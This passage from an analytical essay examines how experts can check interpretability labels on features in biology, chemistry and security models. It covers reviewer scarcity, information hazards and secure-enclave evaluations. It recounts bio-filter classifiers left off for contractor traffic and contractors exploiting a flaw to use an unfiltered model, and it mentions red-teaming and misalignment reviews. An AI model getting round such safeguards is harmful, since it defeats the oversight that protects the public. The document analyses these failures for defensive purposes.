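
| Source and model | What counts as a match | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, ESM-2 | $F_1$ above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept | Up to 25% in a layer |
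| *RumiFold*, main model | A labelling rule based on Swiss-Prot | 13.7% |
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer | The top 20 genes share a database entry more often than chance | 52.4% |
| Kendiukhov, scGPT | The same | 31.0% |

Genes in a group of twenty can match a database entry more often than chance would predict, even if most of the group is unrelated to it. The gene databases also cover broad processes, such as cell division, that involve hundreds of genes.

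Kendiukhov looked for signs that the unannotated features were meaningful too. In the layers examined, at least 95 percent of them belonged to groups of features that tend to be active together, and these groups also contained annotated features. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which covered nearly all its features, so even a meaningless feature would probably have belonged to one.

The atlas also includes a test against real experiments. Other scientists had used CRISPR interference to turn down single genes in human cells and measured the effect on other genes. Kendiukhov ran cell data from 100 of these experiments through Geneformer, and in 92 of them at least one feature changed significantly.

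Forty-eight of the 100 genes were regulators, which control other genes. If the features captured that control, turning down a regulator should change the features associated with its known targets. This happened for only 3 of the 48. The number rose to 5 with an autoencoder trained on a wider range of tissues, but none of the original 3 was among them, which suggests that chance played a large part.

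Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which genes control which. A label such as "genes controlled by this regulator" could therefore match a database well even if the regulator doesn't control those genes. The database of regulators and targets is also incomplete, so missing entries may explain some of the 45 failures.

Features in these models can also track how scientists did an experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports technical as well as biological signals in three models. If one laboratory supplied most of the cells of a certain type, researchers could easily mistake a feature that tracked the laboratory's equipment for one that tracked the cell type. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*,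 avoided this ambiguity by using simulated data, in which the true causes are known. Simulated data can show what the method can recover, but it can't confirm a label on real cells.

### A viral feature on new genomes

One well-known feature in Evo 2, a model of DNA, is active on the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, a harmless area of virology. This viral DNA sometimes becomes part of a bacterium's own genome. The feature is also active where bacteria store short fragments of viral DNA, separated by repeated sequences, as a form of immune memory.

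The Evo 2 researchers tested this by scrambling parts of the DNA. The feature stayed active when they scrambled the viral fragments but stopped activating when they scrambled the repeats. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) interprets this as a sign that the model had learned how viruses relate to bacterial immunity. A simpler explanation is that the feature just recognises the repeats in these places. The experiment was quick and its result clear, but interpreting it still required someone who understands bacterial immunity.

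*LAMBDA* tested the same feature as a detector of viral DNA in other bacterial genomes. In some genomes it was active almost only on the viral regions, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations to detect viral DNA. The label was reasonable overall but unreliable for any given genome, which the published examples could not have shown.

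Software can now automate part of this work. *Genome-Factory* (2025) links the features of DNA models to outside measurements, such as laboratory results or the presence of a known pattern. It describes this component as a first step rather than a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

### Features and biological risk

A team at a 48-hour hackathon tested whether sparse autoencoder features could separate virulent proteins from benign ones. They trained the autoencoders on activations from two models, one that designs proteins and one that predicts their shapes.

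The data consisted of 275 proteins, each labelled only as virulent or benign. The virulent proteins came from an existing collection of hazardous proteins, and the benign ones came from a general database after the team had filtered out known hazards. The collection did not sort its proteins by type of risk, so the team could not test whether any feature tracked a particular type.

The best classifier ranked a virulent protein above a benign one about 82 percent of the time when the test set excluded close relatives of the training proteins. Guessing would give 50 percent. When relatives could appear in both training and test data, the figure rose to 88 percent, because the classifier could partly rely on family resemblance. The best single features reached about 80 percent. An existing tool that doesn't use model internals had scored 92 percent on its own test data.

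The test set had only 55 proteins, so these figures are imprecise. The filter also removed all viral proteins from the benign group, so a feature that recognised viral proteins of any kind might appear to recognise virulence. A database supplied the two labels, but it could not show what the features responded to. The team reported that labelling the features took a great deal of expert work, and suggested using vision-language models or crowdsourcing in future.

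### Computed and measured chemistry

Chemical models usually read a molecule as a string of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Labels about structure are unusually easy to check in this field. Standard software can use a molecule's structure to find every instance of a certain group of atoms, so the check has no gaps like those in Swiss-Prot.

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, checked features against 14 such groups. For a type of carbon found in fewer than one percent of the training molecules, the best feature had an $F_1$ of 0.933 and the best single neuron had 0.079. They also set some features to zero and had the model rebuild the molecule. When they did this with the feature for carbonyl, a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen, the rebuilt molecule lacked that group but kept its main structure.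 This tests the output claim as well as the input claim, and any chemist or chemistry program can confirm the result.

*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) screens features automatically because inspecting them by hand "requires extensive domain expertise". The software looks for features that are more active inside a given group of atoms than elsewhere in the same molecule. One feature was much more active on fluorine atoms attached to ring-shaped carbon structures than on other fluorine atoms. The software ranks features for a person to examine, so experts have less work to do but are still needed.

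Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, counted a feature as interpretable if it matched a pattern from a library of atoms and groups with an $F_1$ of at least 0.5. They also found features that track a character's position in the string representing a molecule, rather than the molecule's chemistry. Writing the same molecule differently can expose these features, since the string can start from any atom. A feature that tracks chemistry should respond to both versions, but one of the position features weakened when the string began with nitrogen instead of carbon.

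Labels about what a molecule does are harder to check than labels about what it contains. Kenneth and colleagues tested predictors on 21 datasets about how the body handles drugs, and those based on features did best on 16. For absorption in the intestine, the most useful features responded to chlorine, fluorine and double-bonded oxygen, which chemists already associated with absorption. For a test involving a liver enzyme, one of the top three features helped distinguish two similar molecules with different effects, but it had no clear interpretation, and the measurements showed only that it was useful.

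Features don't always predict better than the activations they come from. In predicting harm to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, Cohen and colleagues' features scored 0.606 and the original neurons scored 0.603, a difference well within the margin of error. The features concentrated the information, though, since 19 of them predicted about as well as 213 neurons.

*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) compared the features of models of many sizes with 36 properties, most of them computed. Larger models' features corresponded more closely to the properties, but the models' ability to design molecules with desired qualities barely improved beyond about five million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An assessor who inferred design ability from the quality of a chemical model's features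 would have overestimated the larger models' ability.

### Running programs and checking proofs

Computer security offers the clearest outcomes. If someone reports that a certain input crashes a program, anyone with a copy, regardless of their qualifications, can try the input and see whether the program crashes, usually within seconds.

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program is safe, by proving that it has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Testing can't show this, because a program that survives a million inputs may fail on the next. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or a language model wrote the proof.

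A proof establishes only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. Someone who knows the field has to decide whether the proved property is the one that matters. Running a program doesn't establish how serious a flaw is either, and Claude Mythos Preview and the security professionals often disagreed about that.

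These checks also test a model's behaviour rather than any feature's label. A correct proof shows that the model can produce one, but not that a feature labelled "memory errors" tracks memory errors. Running code can help check part of that label by establishing which of the programs that activate the feature contain such errors. The feature might still respond to something that often accompanies them, such as an old-fashioned programming style. To rule that out, a researcher would need programs in the same style without memory errors, and might need a programmer to recognise the style.

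### Why virology is harder

Virologists, like other biologists, can use public databases, which hold the genomes and proteins of known viruses. The official classification of viruses settles many questions about names. If a model takes protein or DNA sequences as input, researchers can compare its features directly with these records.

The features of a general-purpose language model respond to prose, which is harder to check against a database. Swiss-Prot records which amino acids bind zinc, but not which sentences in a paper are about zinc binding. Someone first has to match each passage to the right database entries, and if the passage avoids the usual terms, that person has to know virology.

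Many of the claims that matter most to a hazard assessment aren't in any database. Databases record what people have already found, but an assessor may need to know whether an idea represented in a model would work in practice. Anthropic notes that biological validation requires laboratory experiments as well as computed measures. Such experiments are routine for a zinc-binding site, where a biochemist can change one amino acid and test whether the protein still binds zinc.

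An experiment on a dangerous virus needs a high-containment laboratory, specially trained staff and official approval, which a regulator could reasonably refuse, and it may take months. If the claim is that some change would make a virus more harmful, the most direct test is to make that virus, which would create the danger the assessment is meant to help prevent. A security researcher, by contrast, can usually test a dangerous program on an isolated computer and erase it afterwards.

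Scientists can run safer experiments on a harmless relative of the virus or on one of its proteins in isolation, but these answer narrower questions. A result from cells in a dish may not hold in an animal, and a result from an animal may not hold in people, on whom the deciding test would be unethical. Virologists who know the earlier experiments are best placed to judge how far these results carry over.

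## Finding enough qualified and vetted reviewers

AI companies already ask specialists to judge dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, but only a few at a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. The card reports ratings from three chemistry experts and a median rating from a biology panel, but doesn't give the panel's size.

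One outside estimate is that fewer than ten experts may have been involved. That could be right for the red teaming alone, but five more biologists took part in a separate planning exercise, so the total was probably at least ten.

The chemistry team for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was even smaller, with two experts in chemical weapons defence, according to *Section 2*, a summary of that model's system card. Small efforts go back at least to 2023, when Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on similar tests.

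With so few raters, one person's opinion can change the result. Three chemists tested Mythos 5.1 and rated its help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could offer. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3. The third called it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The average is 2, but it would be 3 without the third chemist. The disagreement didn't affect Anthropic's conclusion, because Anthropic was looking for ratings at the level of a world-leading expert and nobody gave one.

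These experts were helping to assess whether a model had reached CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise have to get from "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Only people close to that level of expertise can judge this with much confidence, so the shortage of specialists that makes new weapons hard to develop also makes reviewers scarce.

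These experts rated the model's advice and did not check feature labels. But a developer that wanted specialists to check labels about hazardous biology or chemistry would probably ask the same people first.

### Hours of work

The personality experiment, in which psychologists judged 723 candidate features, gives a sense of scale. Suppose specialists had to check the same number of labels in a hazardous field, with two reviewers for each label and 15 minutes per review. The 15 minutes is a guess that allows time to read the examples, compare them with passages that almost match and look up a term or two. This illustrative calculation gives

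$$723 \times 2 \times \tfrac{15}{60} \approx 362 \text{ specialist hours}$$

or more than twice the time that Anthropic reported in 2023.

Checking a full set of labels would take much longer. Qwen3.5-27B has about five million features. If one in a thousand concerned a hazardous specialist subject, the same procedure would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for ten reviewers. They would have to repeat most of that work for the next model because its features would be different.

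A language model could shorten the list of features first. Cutting it by 60 percent, as in the personality experiment, would reduce the 2,500 hours to 1,000, but might remove some features that matter.

Reviewers need the right expertise as well as enough time. If 50 of the labels concern one family of viruses, each of those labels needs two reviewers who know that family, and a chemist can't fill in. A pool of ten people could easily include nobody qualified to review some labels and only one person qualified to review many others, leaving no one to give a second opinion.

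### Pay and recruitment

Developers pay well for this knowledge. B2B News' *Anthropic hires weapons expert to block AI misuse* (2026), citing the BBC and Reuters, reports that Anthropic was hiring a specialist in chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The job required at least five years' experience in such areas and knowledge of radiological devices, or "dirty bombs". OpenAI was advertising a salary of up to $455,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical threats, nearly twice what Anthropic was offering.

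At the higher salary, an hour of a specialist's time costs roughly $230, and the 2,500 hours in the example would cost about $570,000. A leading AI company could easily afford that, so money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who are qualified, trustworthy and available.

Anthropic's advert, which covers chemical weapons, explosives and radiological devices, shows how much companies ask of each recruit. Someone with five years' experience in one of these fields may know little about the other two. That person could set policy and recognise obvious dangers in all three, but the company might still need somebody else to check a label about a fine point of chemistry.

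Recruitment continued into July, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was hiring analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These hires make a company's own assessments better informed, but each one may leave one fewer independent expert to review the company.

Reviewers with government experience are harder to hire. People who have worked on weapons programmes, or on defences against them, may have classified knowledge that they can't use in a company's ordinary review, however carefully the company vets them. A company also can't quickly get security clearances for its own virologists. In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant, and the background investigation often takes months.

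Government testers can help ease the shortage of qualified and vetted reviewers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with deep expertise in national security areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. That expertise is more useful for checking claims about harm than claims about the specialist subject.

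### Knowing both fields

Very few people are trained in both a hazardous field and the study of model internals. More people combine biology with machine learning. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics tested how well Mythos 5.1 could model and design RNA sequences, comparing it with 57 people from the top of the US job market for that combination of skills. Someone who does this task well may never have examined a feature inside a language model, but could probably learn to do so faster than most virologists.

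Another solution is to pair biologists with experts in language models. In the planning exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with one such expert. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. Five teams are too few to establish that, and the model helped all of them. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

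The specialists were still better at noticing small technical problems. For example, they saw that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways would involve a trade-off, which the model had not mentioned. Checking a label takes a similar skill, because the main risk is a small error in a plausible description. The exercise therefore supports using generalists to write plans more than to check labels.

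Red teaming also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic used its own science fellows as red-teamers for the first time, and they reported that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

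### The contractor access gap

Reviewers also have to be trustworthy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a serious failure in how the company controlled access for a much larger group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure in detail.

Anthropic uses contractors from outside vendors to talk to its models and judge the answers, which helps train the models. From May 2025 until April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the contractors' platforms. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

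The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so exchanges that a classifier would have caught never reached a reviewer. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find them later.

The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. According to Anthropic, many vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1, the company's lower threshold, concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic also concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

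After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had written on the platforms during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web's figures, with one subtraction, break down as follows:

| Source of the transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
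| All other use | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, but a few conversations could have served good or bad purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The evidence is best for the 62 transcripts from other use, because staff read them all. But the result still depends on who read them. The Next Web mentions only "staff", and a reader without training in biology could miss the significance of a technical question. A specialist would have been most useful for the conversations that could have served either purpose.

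The sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts gives weaker assurance. If 34 of the 378 had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. This matters because Anthropic names red teaming as a job that a threat actor might have taken, and a request for dangerous information looks like ordinary work in that job.

The largest uncertainty is how many harmful conversations Claude failed to flag. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts, so its account gives no indication of that number. A simple random sample would not have helped Anthropic much either. If 100 of the 133 million exchanges were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a one percent chance of including any of them.

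The red-teaming exercises could give a better estimate of how often Claude catches requests for dangerous biology. If Anthropic knows how many of those conversations deliberately sought it, the share Claude flagged would roughly be that rate. The Next Web reports only the number flagged. The estimate might also be too high, because someone who intends harm has more reason to disguise a request. Claude was reading only what the contractors wrote, and a harmless-looking question can lead to a hazardous answer.

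The review therefore shows that obvious misuse outside testing was rare or absent, but not that nobody misused the access. Anthropic seems to accept something close to this. It says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, and it has changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that other undiscovered gaps are the main worry, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a great many conversations.

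In a second incident, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors deliberately exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain the model's weights or any customer data.

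Expert reviewers can have more access than these contractors did. The red-teamers who tested Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual training to avoid harm. A vendor's ordinary hiring check would be a poor basis for granting that access.

### Paid ties and independence

Most people qualified to review a developer's evidence can also earn money from developers. Staff depend on the company for their salaries, and outside consultants may hope for more work. Either may judge honestly, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the relationship affected a favourable assessment.

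Contracts can limit independence too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but kept their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and expect different terms in future.

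Publishing those terms lets readers judge the review. But even an unused veto can affect what the public sees, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften a criticism in advance. A company could also distort the overall record by allowing favourable reviews and blocking unfavourable ones. The METR review was about whether the models might act against their developer's wishes, and did not cover weapons.

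Ties can also arise when an organisation designs the tests used in an assessment. SecureBio, one of the outsiders that Ho and Berg would trust more than a developer, helped to create several of Anthropic's biological tests. Anthropic plans to retire one of them because it doubts that the results are a good guide to real-world success. An organisation might find it harder to reach that conclusion about a test it had helped to create. Excluding everyone who has built such tests would remove some of the most knowledgeable reviewers, so it may be more practical to disclose these ties and add a reviewer who has none.

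Using a model as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked whether a draft of its risk assessment misrepresented or left out anything. Claude took 24 minutes and began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Anthropic published its criticisms, which were specific and included that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. But a company has far more influence over a model it trains than over a consultant it hires.

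### Widening the pool

Recruiting more reviewers would make each assessment less dependent on one person. A single unusual rating among three chemists moved the average by a full point on a four-point scale, but among twelve it would have moved the average by about a quarter of a point. A larger pool would also cover more sub-fields and make it easier to find a second reviewer with no ties to the developer.

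Some of these people have already been vetted through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists and organisations access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer biological restrictions. Being a suitable user doesn't make someone a good reviewer, but the programme shows that a company can vet working biologists without requiring a government clearance.

One argument against expanding the pool of reviewers is that people who pass a check of their qualifications may still pose a risk. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development. Some had presented their work as civilian although it took place at a military institute, which a check of their qualifications would not have exposed. A larger pool also means more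 people who might leak information, and more vendors or managers whose mistakes could go unnoticed for months.

Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher quoted in B2B News, asks whether it is ever safe to use AI systems to handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons, and notes that no treaty or other regulation covers this use. Her concern applies more to specialists who put weapons knowledge into a model or its filters than to a virologist who reads text that a feature already responds to.

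The contractor gap is a good reason not to trust a vendor's screening, but a weaker reason not to let more people check labels. Those 50,000 people could mostly ask a model whatever they liked, with no biological filter. But a virologist checking whether a label names the right subject needs the label and a set of passages, and may not need to use the model at all.

A developer could also divide the work by kind of claim. It could recruit widely among university and hospital virologists to check subject claims, which take up most of the hours. These reviewers would not need to learn anything about weapons. A small group under stricter vetting could check harm claims, since few people outside governments are qualified to judge them.

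## Limiting what reviewers and readers see

A virologist who checks a feature's label has to read the text that activates the feature. If the feature concerns a dangerous subject, both the text and the label may be risky to share. Developers therefore limit what reviewers see, and usually show the public even less.

### Harm from true information

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop without the specifics. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which can help someone who wants to do harm because they have many options and a short list of the most promising ones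 saves a long search.

All three hazards can arise when people check labels. Suppose a model has features for ways of opening locks. A passage that activates one of them may contain working instructions, and a label that names an obscure method may give a burglar a new idea. A list of the features most useful to burglars would be an attention hazard even if every passage came from a public web page. Researchers often take their passages from public text, so attention hazards may be the most common of the three.

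Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so a label that names the wrong class of virus doesn't qualify, although its passages might. But nobody knows which labels are wrong until someone has checked them, so until then a developer has to handle them all as if they were right.

Hiding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. If a developer published labels for ten thousand features but blacked out forty, readers would know which features it was worried about.

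Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) faced these hazards in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, when they tested a model on about a thousand questions related to bacterial weapons and fifteen experts rated the answers. The researchers withheld the model's name because it refused so few questions that publicity could itself be an information hazard. Anyone could already get the model, so naming it would mainly have shown people where to look. Without the name, readers can't repeat the test on the same model.

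One version of Ackerman and colleagues' question set replaces each species name with "[Bacteria X]", and the user fills in a name before running the test. Many other test sets substitute less dangerous organisms. Ackerman and colleagues object that a model may have learned different things about a weapons agent than about its substitute, because less has been published about handling the agent in a laboratory and more about its history as a weapon. A result for the substitute could therefore be too high or too low. Substitution would be even less suitable for checking labels, because the virologist may need to confirm the organism's name.

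### Whether to publish findings about model internals

Interpretability researchers have also debated whether to publish their findings at all. They worried mostly about a different danger, that understanding a model may help someone build a more powerful one. This could happen whatever subject the features concern.

Hobbhahn and Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, recommend deciding case by case how widely to share research. Work that could greatly advance AI capabilities would go first to a few trusted people and organisations, and the rest would be published widely. At the time, they knew of very few capability gains from interpreting particular networks. But they suspected this was only because the tools were still poor, and that better tools would help both safety and capabilities.

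They also collected other people's opinions. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared research freely among its members, kept it from everyone else and promised not to use it to build stronger models. Another contributor expected that anyone who understood models well enough to detect deception could also improve them enormously, and wanted confidentiality agreements and vetting in place before anyone reached that point. One commenter admired the well-known research on "transformer circuits", the mechanisms inside a standard language model, but thought publishing it had been harmful because it inspired new model designs.

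Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because researchers were not yet good at interpretability and needed many more people, including academics, working on it. He thought research too harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing. Stephen Casper largely agreed, and added that publication is safer because techniques that make models easier to interpret often make them perform worse.

There is little evidence on past effects. *Interpretability externalities case study* discusses H3, a design that some safety researchers saw as a capability advance that came from interpretability. One commenter replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, with many fundamental improvements to models. Potts offers this as a defence of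 interpretability, but Soares could cite it as a reason to keep findings private.

Openness also helps to expose mistakes. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that couldn't be compared. That study would have been much harder if either of the first two had been secret.

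These arguments don't settle how to handle a label about a virus. Nanda's case for a large, open field supports publishing methods and labels on harmless subjects, but a developer could accept it and still withhold the passages behind a few hazardous labels.

### What developers and evaluators hold back

One safeguard is an interface through which researchers submit questions about a model or its data and receive only the answers to questions the owner approves. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how this works with PySyft, a software library from the non-profit OpenMined. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to demonstrate the approach on the training data of a non-public language model. The published results contain only answers the owner was willing to give, and readers may never learn which questions it refused. Researchers also can't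 browse the material, so they may miss a problem they didn't think to ask about.

Evaluators keep some questions private, partly because a model that has seen a test during training can get a misleadingly high score. MLCommons, an industry consortium, had a reserve of prompts for its AILuminate safety test that no model had processed. But readers can't check private questions for mistakes. FutureHouse found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions and answers.

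Developers often publish summaries instead of transcripts. For example, Anthropic's account of its contractors' unfiltered conversations gave counts and a verdict, so an outside biologist cannot judge whether Anthropic's staff read the conversations correctly.

Finally, developers redact documents. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives two grounds for redacting text: it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Bostrom's catalogue of hazards covers both, since it includes the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property, though that harm falls on the firm. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]", so a reader can't tell from the entry what the appendix was about or which ground applied.

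### The missing incident in the August 2026 report

When Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the report for Anthropic, it criticized, among other things, the removal of all details of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

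According to The Next Web, Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and said that, given more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. The Next Web lists the redaction third, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have made that concession about it.

The blogger thezvi read the published report and could not tell whether the missing incident was worse than the ones Anthropic disclosed. Overall, thezvi considered the report modestly good news, but only if the redacted material wouldn't change that judgment much. Anthropic also described the failures it disclosed as a representative sample, which readers cannot verify without knowing what it left out.

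Claude's objection deserves some weight because Claude had seen the incident and was criticising the company that trained it. But Claude may not have known every reason for the redaction, and readers might not have learned much from a description abstract enough to be safe. Outsiders can't tell whether the objection is right because they don't know what happened.

### Secure computation

Outside testing of a private model used to require either the evaluators to give their prompts to the developer, which risked contaminating the test, or the developer to give the model's weights to the evaluators, which risked the loss of valuable property. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this choice from Google DeepMind's perspective. Secure enclaves offer a way to avoid both risks.

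An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The computer's chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash, a short fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. In a check called attestation, each party compares this fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to, and sends its material only if the two match.

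To run a test, the developer sends its encrypted weights to the enclave and the evaluator sends its encrypted prompts. Both parties approve the code that will run. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down. If some of the code is secret, its owner can hide those parts as long as a program confirms that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

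In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the rest preparing the test and agreeing on it.

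The trial showed that the procedure could work, but it involved no real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges this and describes two pilots in 2026 that did protect confidential material. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the AILuminate reserve, some of which concerned chemical and biological hazards. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content.

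In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give the technical details but no scores for the model. They report that the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review, which people still have to handle themselves. AVERI's staff also judged the model's answers.

The evaluators had to trust Google more than the enclave design is meant to require. In principle, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In these pilots, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. The model also depended on proprietary Google code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't have all of it inspected. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement.

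In January 2026, before these pilots, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that such methods needed to become significantly more efficient to be viable for leading models. The pilots made progress, but with a light model on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which the pilots did not test.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system that also leaves a public record. The auditor first agrees on a test with a regulator. The enclave then publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that received that score.

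For their prototype, Trask, Messing and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta. Running the model in an enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip, mostly because it used ordinary processors. They put the overhead of an enclave on a modern graphics chip below 5 percent.

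Schnabl and colleagues also point out that running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves makes a false result harder to pass off, because readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. They add that it makes a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model and the questions.

All these projects tested a model's answers, not its features. An enclave could probably run code that records activations too, but the virologist judging a feature's label would still have to see the passages that activate the feature. A signed score proves only that a certain model got that score on a certain test, not that the test was well designed.

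### What a reviewer's approval proves

The less a reviewer sees, the less their approval proves. Suppose a locksmith is checking the label "pin-tumbler locks":

| What the locksmith sees | What approval can show |
|---|---|
| The label alone | The term names a real kind of lock |
| The label and the developer's summary of the passages | The label fits the summary |
| Passages with the names of locks removed | The label fits the descriptions that remain |
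| Full passages chosen by the developer | The label fits those passages |
| Full passages, and the feature's activity on passages the locksmith wrote | The label also holds up against similar locks |

The effect on the evidence can be large. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $a$ the chance that the reviewer approves a correct label, and $m$ the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong one. Among the approved labels, the share that are wrong is

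$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{e\,m}{e\,m + (1-e)\,a}$$

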